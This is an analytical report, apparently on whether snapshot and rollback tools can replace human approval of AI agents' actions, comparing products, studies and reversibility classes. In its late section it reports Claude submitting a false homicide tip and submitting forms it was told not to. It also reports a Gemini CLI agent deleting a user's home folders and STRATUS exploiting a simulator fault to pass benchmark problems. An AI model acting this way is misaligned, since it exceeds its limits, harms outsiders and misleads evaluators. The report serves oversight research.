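Anthropic's experiment compared human approval with another safeguard that acts before a command runs, and did not test rollback. A company that removed the prompts and relied on snapshots alone would have let all 1,053 commands run, including the 143 that testers refused. Its losses would depend on its recovery rate, which the experiment couldn't measure because none of the commands ran. The result supports the premise that approval catches few mistakes, but doesn't test the other four premises of the case for recovery.

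Poor human attention is a doubtful reason to prefer recovery, because recovery also needs a person to notice that something has gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents' work by running tests and inspecting the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found that people looking through a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

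## How snapshot and rewind tools work, and what they cover

Tools that vendors call "rewind" or "rollback" differ a great deal in what they save, so a company has to check what a tool can and cannot restore before it stops requiring approval for an agent's actions.

### One session, from snapshot to restore

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a loyalty discount to a small online shop. The agent works on the developer's machine, with a development database that holds a copy of the shop's data for testing. A tool takes a snapshot before the agent starts. The agent then makes four changes:

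- It edits three program files with its editing tool.
- It runs a shell command that installs a software package and rewrites the file listing the project's packages.
- It restructures the customer table in the development database and, by mistake, deletes the column of phone numbers.
- It restarts the web server with new settings.

The developer tries the discount and it works. Ten minutes later they open a customer's page, notice that the phone number is missing, and choose the restore point from just before their request. How much of the earlier state the tool restores depends on how it made the snapshot.

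### Saving files

The simplest method is a log of the agent's own file operations. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one in OpenDev, a command-line coding agent. The log records every file the agent creates, modifies or deletes through its tools, and one command undoes those operations. In the shop example, undoing them would restore the three program files but not the package list, because a shell command changed that file.

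OpenDev therefore also keeps a shadow repository in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use to record successive versions of a project's files. The shadow repository is separate from the developer's own, so the agent's many snapshots don't clutter the developer's history. When the user asks for an undo, OpenDev compares the current files with the snapshot and restores the earlier versions of those that differ. This works whether an editing tool or a shell command changed the file, so the list of packages is restored too.

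The installed package may well stay after the rewind, since developers usually tell Git to ignore the folder that holds packages. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that checkpoints at this level preserve only the files under version control, while an agent may also fill databases, change configuration and start services. In the shop, the phone numbers are still missing and the server is still running with its new settings.

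File checkpoints are quick to save and restore, and they take up little space. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of when coding agents benefit from checkpoints, measured an average of 4.4 seconds to save one and 9.7 seconds to restore it, with a compressed size of about 14 MB. Saving one takes less time than the 16 seconds reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically needed for a plain prompt. These figures don't include the time people spend working out what went wrong, which is the slowest part of a recovery.

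### Saving a database

Copying a large database before each of an agent's actions would be slow, so snapshot tools can use a technique called copy-on-write instead. Storage software keeps data in blocks. To take a snapshot, it records which blocks make up the current data without copying them. When the agent later changes a block, the software writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old block for the snapshot. The snapshot is therefore almost instant and takes up extra space only as the data changes.

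Neon builds database branches this way. A branch is a separate version of a database that starts from a chosen moment and shares all its unchanged blocks with the original. In *Replit App History*, a post for Neon, Soto (2025) explains how Replit uses branches to let people preview an old version of their app before restoring it. If a user previews a checkpoint from three days ago, Replit requests a branch from that exact time, connects a temporary copy of the app to it, and loads the matching code and agent memory. The developer of the shop could open a customer's page in the preview and confirm that the phone number is there, without affecting the current app. If they then restored the checkpoint, Replit would make the branch their current database.

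Neon can start a branch at any recent moment because it keeps a history of changes. Older methods of point-in-time restore also use a history, a log where the database software records each change in order. To recover the data as it stood at 2:59 p.m., before the mistake at 3:00, an administrator loads an older full copy and the software replays the log up to 2:59. That can take a long time for a large database.

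A service can also delay deletion by hiding deleted data for a period before erasing it, as the hosting company Railway does. Delayed deletion needs no snapshot, but it helps only with deletions. If an agent overwrote every phone number with a zero, the hidden data would not include the old numbers.

Code and data often have to be restored together. Soto points out that restoring the code alone won't produce a working app if the database's structure has changed. The shop's old program files depend on a column of phone numbers that no longer exists, so restoring only the files could make the app fail in a new way.

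### Saving a whole machine

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents Planarian, the most complete design with published measurements. Its restore points, called statepoints, cover the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox and changes the agent has made to a database outside it.

To create a statepoint, Planarian waits for any tool call in progress to finish and freezes the programs in the sandbox. It saves their memory, takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files, and records how far the agent has got in its sequence of calls to the outside database, then lets the programs continue. If any of these steps fails, Planarian does not treat the statepoint as valid. Restoring a statepoint would reverse all four of the agent's changes, including the server's new settings, if the shop's development database ran inside the sandbox.

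Planarian can't take a snapshot of a database that somebody else runs, so it prepares to reverse each command individually. In one atomic transaction, a program between the agent and the database saves the rows that a command is about to change or delete, runs the command, and records which rows the command affected. During a rollback, the program works through its records in reverse order, restoring changed and deleted rows and removing any that the agent added. Planarian then restores the files and, last, the running programs.

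Guo and colleagues measured Planarian's overhead by recording agents' actions and replaying them with and without it. They took a snapshot after every tool call, which is as often as an approval gate could interrupt the agent.

| Tasks replayed | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
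| 50 tasks on an outside database | 3% | Not tested |

Planarian is faster than full copying because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. It also does much of this work while the agent waits for the language model's next output, so snapshots cause less noticeable delay when the model is slower. Changes to the outside database took 1.3 times as long to send and confirm, but those calls are so short that they added less than 0.3% to the total time.

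These results support the premise that recovery requires few resources, at least for the computer's part of the work. They don't show how often recovery succeeds, because Guo and colleagues report no failure rate for restores and did not study people trying to find and reverse real mistakes.

The design also covers less than "whole machine" suggests. The prototype can reverse outside changes only when the agent makes them with database commands. Planarian blocks any outside request it can't reverse, so it relies on confinement for those requests, as GoEx does. The guarantee that local and outside data will match assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the database, which isn't true of a live table of orders that customers update all day. Restoring a running program can also repeat a message or payment that it had already sent.

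Agents can also use rollback themselves, going back to an earlier point to try something else. In a test on three video games, an agent with Planarian scored 15 times as high at Mario as one without it, and 1.4 times as high at the other two. Rollback didn't account for all of the gain, since an agent that took snapshots but couldn't return to them also beat the baseline. Guo and colleagues had anticipated this, because taking a snapshot can alter a game's timing. Even so, the result is some evidence that an agent may do better work when it can discard a failed attempt, a benefit the cost formula leaves out.

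### What current products restore

Commercial tools cover less than Planarian in some respects and more in others. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, GitHub's for its command-line coding agent Copilot CLI, and Replit's for its checkpoints. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* covers the Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. The Agent Rewind entry combines a Rubrik product brief with the company's statements to IT Brew.

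| Product | What a rewind restores | Main gaps the company states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that the agent changed with its editing tools | Changes from shell commands; most edits by subagents; linked files |
| Copilot CLI | Files that Copilot changed | Files over 10 MB; turns that changed more than 500 files; files the user has edited since |
| Google ADK | The state and saved files of one session | Data shared across sessions; outside systems |
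| Replit checkpoints | Project files, packages, settings and agent memory; the development database if the user selects it | The production database |
| Rubrik Agent Rewind | Files, databases, configurations and code repositories | Bank transfers and actions outside the customer's systems are harder to undo |

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts. In the shop example, rewinding would restore the three program files but undo none of the other changes. Rewinding also misses most edits made by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, and Anthropic tells users to rely on Git for those edits. This gap is easier to overlook than the one for shell commands, because a user who makes one request may not know which helper edited which file. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default it deletes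 a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one.

GitHub's redesign of its rewind feature shows how hard it is to decide what a rewind should cover. In June 2026, GitHub described a rewind that used Git to return the entire workspace to an earlier state. That reversed changes from shell commands, but it also erased the user's later edits and deleted any new files, and nobody could undo the rewind. By September, GitHub described a rewind that reverts only the files Copilot changed and skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote. The newer design protects later work, but it won't repair a damaged file if the user has edited it since. GitHub's page still displays the old warning beside the new description, so users can't tell from the page whether a rewind will spare their edits or reverse changes from shell commands.

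Google's toolkit covers the least of the five. An ADK rewind restores only what the toolkit stores for one session, and Google leaves developers to restore any outside system the agent has changed. The toolkit alone would reverse none of the four changes to the shop. The rewind also isn't atomic, so Google advises against rewinding an active session.

After an ADK rewind, the model no longer receives the requests the user has undone, although they stay in the log for people to examine. This keeps the agent from relying on changes that no longer exist, but the agent also loses the evidence of what went wrong and may repeat the mistake. Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a note describing the rollback and the results of earlier attempts. Claude Code lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both.

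Replit's checkpoints save the contents of the database, but a rollback doesn't restore them by default. To restore the development database, the user has to select "Database" among the additional options. Someone who misses that option gets the mismatch Soto warned about. The production database needs a separate point-in-time restore. Users who roll back too far can roll forward again, as long as they haven't made new changes since.

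Rubrik's Agent Rewind has the widest stated coverage. It records an agent's inputs, memory, prompts and tool calls and links them to snapshots, so an administrator can trace a damaged record to the instruction that caused it. Rubrik promises to reverse only the agent's changes, without restoring the whole system. The errors it is meant to fix are often easy-to-miss changes to a company's own records. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* repeats two of the company's examples: an agent that cut the link between a deal and a customer's account, and an automation that revoked hundreds of users' access. When the product launched in August 2025, it had a waiting list for early access. According to IT Brew, it takes snapshots only of environments that another Rubrik product already monitors.

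Snapshots are less safe when a tool stores them where the agent can delete files. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck package installation. The agent then ran a deletion command on the user's home folders. OpenDev stores its shadow repository in the user's home folder, so a similar command could delete the snapshots along with the work. Techzine's *Rubrik introduces AI agent and security layer for Claude Code* reports that in June 2026 Rubrik began offering code repository snapshots that nobody can alter and that it stores outside the development environment. They are meant for cases where ordinary version control fails, such as when an agent overwrites a project's history or deletes all its branches.

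### How reliably the tools restore

A convincing restore test would damage known data, use the tool to recover it and compare the result with the original. No independent party appears to have published such a test of Agent Rewind or the other four products. The best-known report of success comes from a vendor, Replit, whose spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the database deletion of July 2025.

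The broadest evidence from real use comes from Hapuarachchi's study, which collected public reports about 38 agent products and toolkits up to early November 2026. For each system, it recorded at most one real-use case for each of eight kinds of safeguard, 128 cases in all. Of these, 19 ended in full recovery, 54 in partial recovery and 45 in failure, and the outcome of the other ten was unclear. Rollback fully recovered the agent's work in one of 15 cases, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27.

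Some of the failures result directly from the tools' boundaries. A user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not its subagents' edits. Logs had a better record, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 cases, because they helped people diagnose the damage and repair it by hand. Human approval had a mixed record, with seven recoveries and nine failures in 22 cases.

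Using one in 15 as the recovery rate in the cost formula would be a mistake. For 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was a report on GitHub's issue tracker, where someone whose rewind worked has little reason to post. Hapuarachchi also warns against reading the counts as failure rates. But the tools' developers seldom publish their own measurements, so there is no better public figure. A company that wants to rely on recovery would have to measure its own rate by having its staff run drills on a damaged copy of its data.

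Little research on agents covers rollback so far. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that carry information from one task to the next. Only 27 include any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The survey covers the research literature rather than the market, where Hapuarachchi found at least a documented form of rollback in 34 of 38 systems. The count of 27 is also approximate, because it combines tools that correct an agent's memory, tools that reverse a half-finished task and tools that undo effects on outside systems. When two coders independently labelled a sample, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback.

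Interest is growing. None of the surveyed works from before 2025 covered the topic, but 9.5% of those from 2026 did. Yet Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information was corrupted, or what resources recovery required. The survey's search ended in June 2026, three months before Planarian reported how long its snapshots and rollbacks take.

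## Actions that can be restored, compensated or neither

A snapshot alone doesn't make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A version history or a copy made before the action holds the earlier state in full.
- The actor can write that state back with the authority it already has, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

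In the example of the deleted customer orders, the first condition holds if the database keeps a continuous history. The second depends on whose authority counts. A company's administrator can start a restore, but an agent whose login allows it only to read and delete rows cannot. The third condition fails if, for example, a courier firm has already cancelled a delivery because the order was missing.

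Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define one of their five classes. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a file |
| Restorable | Writing back the earlier state, under the three conditions | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A known further action with an acceptable result and a limited, predictable cost | Booking a room that the guest can cancel for a set fee |
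| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Sending a confidential file to a stranger |

An action with several effects belongs to the class of its least reversible effect, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as irreversible by default. A company can change the class of some actions by preparing for them. For example, edits to a private file become restorable if software saves a copy before each one, but saving copies doesn't make a disclosure restorable.

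### Why two classifications disagree about email

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action is normally called idempotent if running it twice has the same result as running it once. Zhai and colleagues use the word for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, for which "no effect" is a clearer name. Their formula alone would also cover overwriting every phone number with a zero, since doing so twice is no worse than doing it once.

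They class an action as reversible if it has an exact inverse. Creating a file is reversible, for example, because the agent can delete it, even if someone has already read it. They class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi class a message to an outsider as irreversible.

The two groups are answering different questions. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their instructions while an agent is working, so compensation only has to produce a result that suits the new instructions. A second email is enough if the agent has invited guests to an indoor dinner and the user now wants a barbecue, but it does very little if the agent has sent the guests' medical details to the wrong caterer. Because the same tool sends both messages, the stricter class is a safer basis for deciding whether a person should approve an email before the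 agent sends it.

### How compensation works

Database researchers developed the idea of compensation long before language-model agents existed. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to handle a long task as several smaller transactions. A single large transaction is impractical when a task takes hours or involves several companies' databases, because other users could have to wait until the task finishes.

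In a saga, each step becomes permanent as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating step that counteracts it. If the third step fails, the software runs the compensating step for the second and then the one for the first (Chang and Geng, 2025, *SagaLLM*). It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

The drawback of a saga is that other people can act on a finished step before the whole saga succeeds or fails. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them taken. One customer books the last five. A second customer asks for three, and the airline turns them down. The first customer then cancels, which returns the flight to 95 reservations. The second customer still has no seats, but would have had three if the first booking had never happened.

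Korth and colleagues call compensation "sound" if everything ends up as it would have without the original action. They prove that compensation is sound when its operations and everyone else's can happen in any order with the same result. Adding $2 to an account and later subtracting it meets this test even if other people add money in between, as long as nobody makes a decision based on the balance. The canceled booking fails the test because the seat limit had already affected someone else. An agent's mistakes are therefore harder to compensate for when they tie up something scarce, such as seats, stock or appointments.

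Compensation also involves choices that restoring a snapshot doesn't. When a customer returns goods, the store has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, and whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered after the sale. Korth and colleagues leave out actions that compensation can't reverse, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile.

### A trip that fails halfway

Suppose an agent is booking a $1,200 trip for a user. It reserves a flight with a $75 cancellation fee, then a hotel room, and the hotel places a $100 hold on the user's card. The agent then charges the card for the trip. The payment goes through, but the connection drops and the agent receives only a timeout error. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well agents recover from faults, describes this kind of failure.

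If the agent assumes that the payment failed, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, as a saga requires. But if the payment went through, the user has paid $1,200 for a canceled trip. If the agent tries the payment again instead, the user may pay twice. The agent needs to check with the payment service whether the charge went through before it can choose the right compensating step. It may discover the charge only after canceling both bookings, and then issue a refund.

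| Step | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the flight | Cancel the reservation | The $75 fee |
| Reserve the hotel | Cancel the room | The $100 hold until the bank releases it; the hotel has the user's name and dates and may have turned away another guest |
| Charge the card | Refund the charge | The user may wait several days for the money |

All three steps can be compensated if the agent knew the cancellation terms in advance and the user accepts whatever cancelling does not undo. Booking the same flight on a non-refundable ticket could not be compensated.

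Compensation, like exact restoration, can lower the value of asking first, but how much depends heavily on what compensating costs. In the cost formula, suppose a mistaken trip costs $1,200 if nobody cancels it, canceling costs $75, and someone cancels 95% of mistaken trips in time. Compensation then removes 89% of the losses that an approval gate would otherwise prevent. If canceling costs $600, compensation removes just under half of them.

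### Tests of compensation and undo in agents

Chang and Geng designed SagaLLM to apply sagas to agents. Outside the language model, it keeps a log of what the agents have done, along with confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and which bookings depend on others. It still includes user approval. In their travel example, the user chooses the itinerary before any booking starts and checks the revised plan if a booking fails.

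In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four language models scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding, some with a disruption partway through. After a traffic alert at 1:00 p.m., DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which a driver set off for an airport he had already reached at 12:40 under the original schedule. An external log is useful because an agent that loses track of its past actions in this way can't identify which ones to compensate for. Much stronger models have since appeared and may not make the same mistakes. Chang and Geng report no success rates, and their test problems involved planning schedules, not canceling real bookings.

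Zhai and colleagues measured the benefit of compensation using simulated tools. They changed an agent's instructions after it had taken an action that conflicted with the new ones, and a separate model scored the final result from 1 to 5. An agent that went back to the earliest conflicting action and compensated for it scored 3.07 on average, compared with 2.78 for one that carried on under the new instructions. An agent that had the final instructions from the start scored 3.79. Knowing early what the user wanted therefore helped more than compensating later, which supports reviewing a plan before the agent acts on it.

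*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents repair failing cloud services without human approval. The agents may run only commands that the system can undo. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead.

The repair agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. The software records the state before each batch and calculates a severity score after it from alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If the score has risen, the software undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and undoing the batch returns it to 15.

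STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud. It solved only two when it had one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts. Those failed attempts tended to make the system harder to repair. The sample is small, but it is better evidence that undo can help an agent do useful work than Planarian's video-game scores are. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight of the problems it exploited the fact that restarting a component cleared the simulated fault. Restarting might not clear a real fault.

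Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves a service in a worse state than before it acted. The proof assumes that undo is exact and that no other agent is changing the service at the same time. It also doesn't cover what happens during a batch. If a customer gets an error message while the score is at 30, undoing the batch can't reverse that, so it doesn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's third condition.

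The results support letting agents work without approval where software can measure within minutes whether a change made things worse. Few tasks have such a measure. For example, an agent that booked the wrong hotel would not raise any severity score.

### Hard cases

An agent publishes next year's prices by mistake and deletes the post a minute later. The website looks the same, but some readers now know the prices. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. They are more lenient about incidental notifications. If deleting an order also sends the customer a cancellation notice, they class the deletion by whether the order can be recovered, but acknowledge that a reviewer who counted the notice might choose a stricter class. A company that relied on the labels alone could let an agent delete orders without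 approval, and customers could then receive false cancellation notices.

An agent that gives a contractor access to the wrong folder can withdraw the access with one command, but the contractor may already have copied the files. An agent can also remove its own administrator rights and then need a person to restore them. Waghmare and Sufi class access changes as hard to recover. This fits both cases, but it may be too strict for a change that the agent can reverse before anyone uses the new access.

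If an agent puts a database password in a public code repository and the company replaces it ten minutes later, nobody can undo the disclosure, and someone may already have copied data. But the old password no longer works, so the loss is probably much smaller than if nobody had noticed. Fast action can therefore reduce the harm from an irreversible mistake, but classifying the mistake as irreversible doesn't show by how much.

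Whether a company can reverse a mistaken payment on its own depends on whether it received or sent the money. If an agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund the second charge itself, although the customer may have incurred an overdraft fee. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company needs that supplier or a bank to return the money. Zhai and colleagues classify settled payments as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi allow for compensation, but warn that having a refund command doesn't show that the consequences are limited.

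Waghmare and Sufi tested whether reopening a closed browser tab restores unsaved text. Text in an ordinary text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three. If the page had saved every change in the browser's local storage, the text came back in all three. Because the results vary, no single label fits closing a tab, and an agent would do better to copy the text first than to guess whether it will come back.

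### How common each class is

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed the labels for 150 tools, again with AI assistance, and approved most of the new ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. He rated 148 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence.

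| Draft label | Tools in registry | Tools reviewed | Labels the reviewer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| Restorable | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Compensable | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 115 | 34 | 30 |

The reviewer kept 75 of the 148 draft labels, made 67 stricter and made six more lenient. Of the 31 tools labeled "restorable" in the draft, only one kept that label, while 15 were changed to "compensable," ten to "hard to recover" and five to "irreversible." Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the recovery.

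Selective replacement relies most on the restorable class, but that class covers only 15% of the 203 tools that change something, even if every draft label is right, and the review changed almost all of its labels. The review can't show which set of labels is correct, because one of the authors did it after seeing the AI's suggestions. Either way, a company needs to check the three conditions on its own systems before removing an approval gate, rather than rely on a list that describes a tool as restorable.

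The irreversible share is much smaller when counting actions instead of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the registry, 21% of all tools are labeled irreversible, or 57% of those that change something.

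The gap exists mainly because agents use some tools far more than others. Suppose a coding agent has five tools, which read files, search them, edit them, run tests and send email. Only the last, one tool in five, is irreversible. If the agent makes 124 calls to the other tools and sends one email, 0.8% of its actions are irreversible. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents work with many repeated calls, such as editing files, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

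The labels also measure different things. Waghmare and Sufi normally label a tool by the broadest effect it can have, so a database tool that can delete records gets a strict label even if agents mostly use it for harmless lookups. Claude instead judged individual calls in context. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

Zhai and colleagues use the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible to predict how many of an agent's actions will be hard to undo. That works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. In one of their own runs, three-quarters of the available tools were compensable or irreversible, but eight of the agent's first nine steps were idempotent or reversible. The run isn't typical, because the researchers changed the instructions soon after the first compensable action, but it shows how much the mix of available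 tools can differ from the mix of actions an agent takes.

Anthropic's figure is encouraging for replacing some approvals with rollback, because requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt an agent about once in 125 calls. But rollback can't necessarily handle the other 99.2%. Those calls include reading, which needs no recovery, as well as actions that can be compensated for or are hard to recover from, and Anthropic doesn't give a share for each.

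The share of irreversible actions may also rise as agents take on other kinds of work. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that the share of usage involving tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, but some make financial transactions. In some jobs, the share of irreversible actions is already high. A customer-service agent that reads a question, looks up an order and sends a reply takes one irreversible action in every three calls. If irreversible actions required approval, a person would have to approve every reply.

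## Why rollback cannot undo effects outside the system

Rollback writes an old state over a new one, so it works only on systems that a company can write to. The main objection to replacing approval with recovery is that an agent's actions can have effects beyond those systems. Better snapshots don't help, because the company already has a copy of the earlier state but doesn't control somebody else's system. Vanlightly's essay *Remediation*, prompted partly by the Replit deletion, gives the example of an email that reaches the wrong person and "can't be unread" once that person has read it.

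Because rollback can't undo an external action, it does nothing to lower the value of an approval gate in front of one. But that doesn't mean the gate was worth having in the first place. With a 1% error rate and a $1 review, a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes is worth the cost only if a mistake does more than about $111 of damage. For the reviewer who catches 13.6%, the figure is about $735. An agent that sends a colleague the wrong lunch order can't take the message back, but the mistake does too little damage to justify requiring approval.

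### The output commit problem

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed, in systems where several computers work together by exchanging messages. Suppose one computer crashes and restarts from a state saved a minute earlier. The others can also return to earlier states so that all their records agree. But if the system includes a cash machine, a customer may have left with cash during that minute, and the restarted system has no record of paying it out.

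A system that may roll back must hold each output until it is sure it will never return to a point before that output. Meeting this condition is called the output commit problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that restart from checkpoints, describes the trouble with agents as a case of this problem, citing Strom and Yemini's 1985 work and a 2002 survey by Elnozahy and colleagues.

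If a system only has to recover from crashes, it can release an output after a short wait. It first stores enough information to reconstruct its state at the moment of the output, so no later crash can force it back to an earlier point. But people roll back an agent because they have decided it did the wrong thing, and they may decide that a minute or a month later. Storing more data can't rule out a later decision to roll back past the output.

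A company can meet the condition for an agent's email by having a person or an automated check review and accept it before it goes out, or by deciding in advance to live with whatever the agent sends. The second option gives up on recovery, so a company that wants a safeguard for external effects still needs the kind of review before action that rollback was supposed to replace.

### Disclosures, transfers and consequences

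Waghmare and Sufi classify actions by how far someone can undo them. It also helps to ask who would have to undo them, and one mistaken order can show three different answers. Suppose a furniture shop's agent orders 500 chairs from a supplier instead of 50, pays a deposit, and mistakenly attaches a spreadsheet of prices charged by the supplier's competitors. The shop notices the next morning and restores its own order records.

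Sharing the spreadsheet disclosed the prices to the supplier, and no later action can undo that. The supplier may agree to delete the file, but anyone who read it will still know the prices in the next negotiation. The shop can only try to make that knowledge less valuable, for instance by renegotiating its other contracts.

The deposit is a transfer, which the shop can get back in full if the supplier agrees. The recovery rate for transfers therefore depends on the contract and on the other party's goodwill and bank balance. Better snapshots won't raise that rate, though a cancellation period in the contract might.

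By the time the shop calls, the supplier may also have cut timber for 500 chairs and turned another customer away. These consequences remain even if the supplier returns the deposit and deletes the file. They tend to grow with time, so calling after ten minutes helps much more than calling after a week.

Vanlightly points out that agents which only gather information can still do damage, because people and other software act on what they report. If an agent with read-only access tells a manager that the shop is out of chairs, and the manager orders more, the agent has changed nothing that could be rolled back. Corrupted data can also trigger actions in other systems, and Vanlightly compares the risk of mistaken automated trades to the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital.

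### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them.

The tip claimed its writer had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page described no suspect. The tip asked the police to get in touch, but Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

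According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. This is easy to overlook because filling in a form looks routine and the harm depends on who reads it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on October 7, for a total delay of 81 days. The department had not known about the tip until then. Staff searched the website's records and found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes a statement in which the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

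Even if Anthropic had kept a perfect snapshot of its test environment from 11:26 that night, restoring it would not have changed the police records. If the snapshot had included the transcript, restoring it might also have erased the evidence that later let the company find the tip. Anthropic's own systems were working normally, so there was no missing table or broken website to alert its staff. The people best placed to notice an external effect are often outsiders, who may not know that an agent caused it.

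Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip and other incidents, describes their real-world impact as minimal. That is fair, but the harm stayed small largely because of the recipient's safeguards. A police spam filter stopped the tip, and officials haven't explained why. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, but the department never processed them. Had the tip reached detectives, they might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and an apology in October would not have restored that time.

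A person asked to approve the homicide tip would almost certainly have refused. But few companies would pay someone to approve every step of an automated test on random webpages late on a Saturday night. Blocking all form submissions would have been much cheaper, if software enforced the block. In another evaluation, Search Engine Journal reports, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page. An approval gate has to hold the request itself, since the agent may not recognize which click is the last one.

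Anthropic responded by ending the test, adding a validation step for future tests and cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Each measure acts before an effect leaves the system, and none involves rollback.

### How a restore can add external effects

Restoring a checkpoint can make matters worse outside the system. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to pay Bob $500. The software saves a checkpoint, and the agent makes the transfer. A service that should confirm the receipt then returns a malformed response, and the agent crashes. The software restores the checkpoint, which has no record of the payment, so the agent pays again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

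Payment services typically prevent double charges with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to each request. The server stores the label with the result. If the connection drops and the caller repeats the request with the same label, the server returns the stored result instead of charging again.

This works for an ordinary program, which keeps the label and sends the same request twice. In the example, the agent generates its label after the checkpoint, so the restore erases it and the agent writes a new one. The bank finds no match and treats the request as a new payment. Both payments have valid labels in the bank's records, so neither looks wrong by itself. Using the model's most predictable setting doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change what the model writes.

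Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. They connected it to simulated services, including a bank that checked for repeated labels and a cloud company that set up servers on request. Each checkpoint came just before the irreversible step. A service carried out the action twice in all ten trials with a restore, and in none of the ten trials without one.

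Ten trials in a setup built to expose the fault are a poor guide to how often it happens in practice. But the comparison does show that the restore caused the duplicates, since the same agent made none without it. Outside the laboratory, Zheng and colleagues found reports of trouble with the side effects of tool calls in all 12 agent toolkits and products they surveyed. CrewAI users described emails being sent again, and n8n users described repeated charges. Some of these cases came from ordinary retries rather than a rewind. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would run exactly once.

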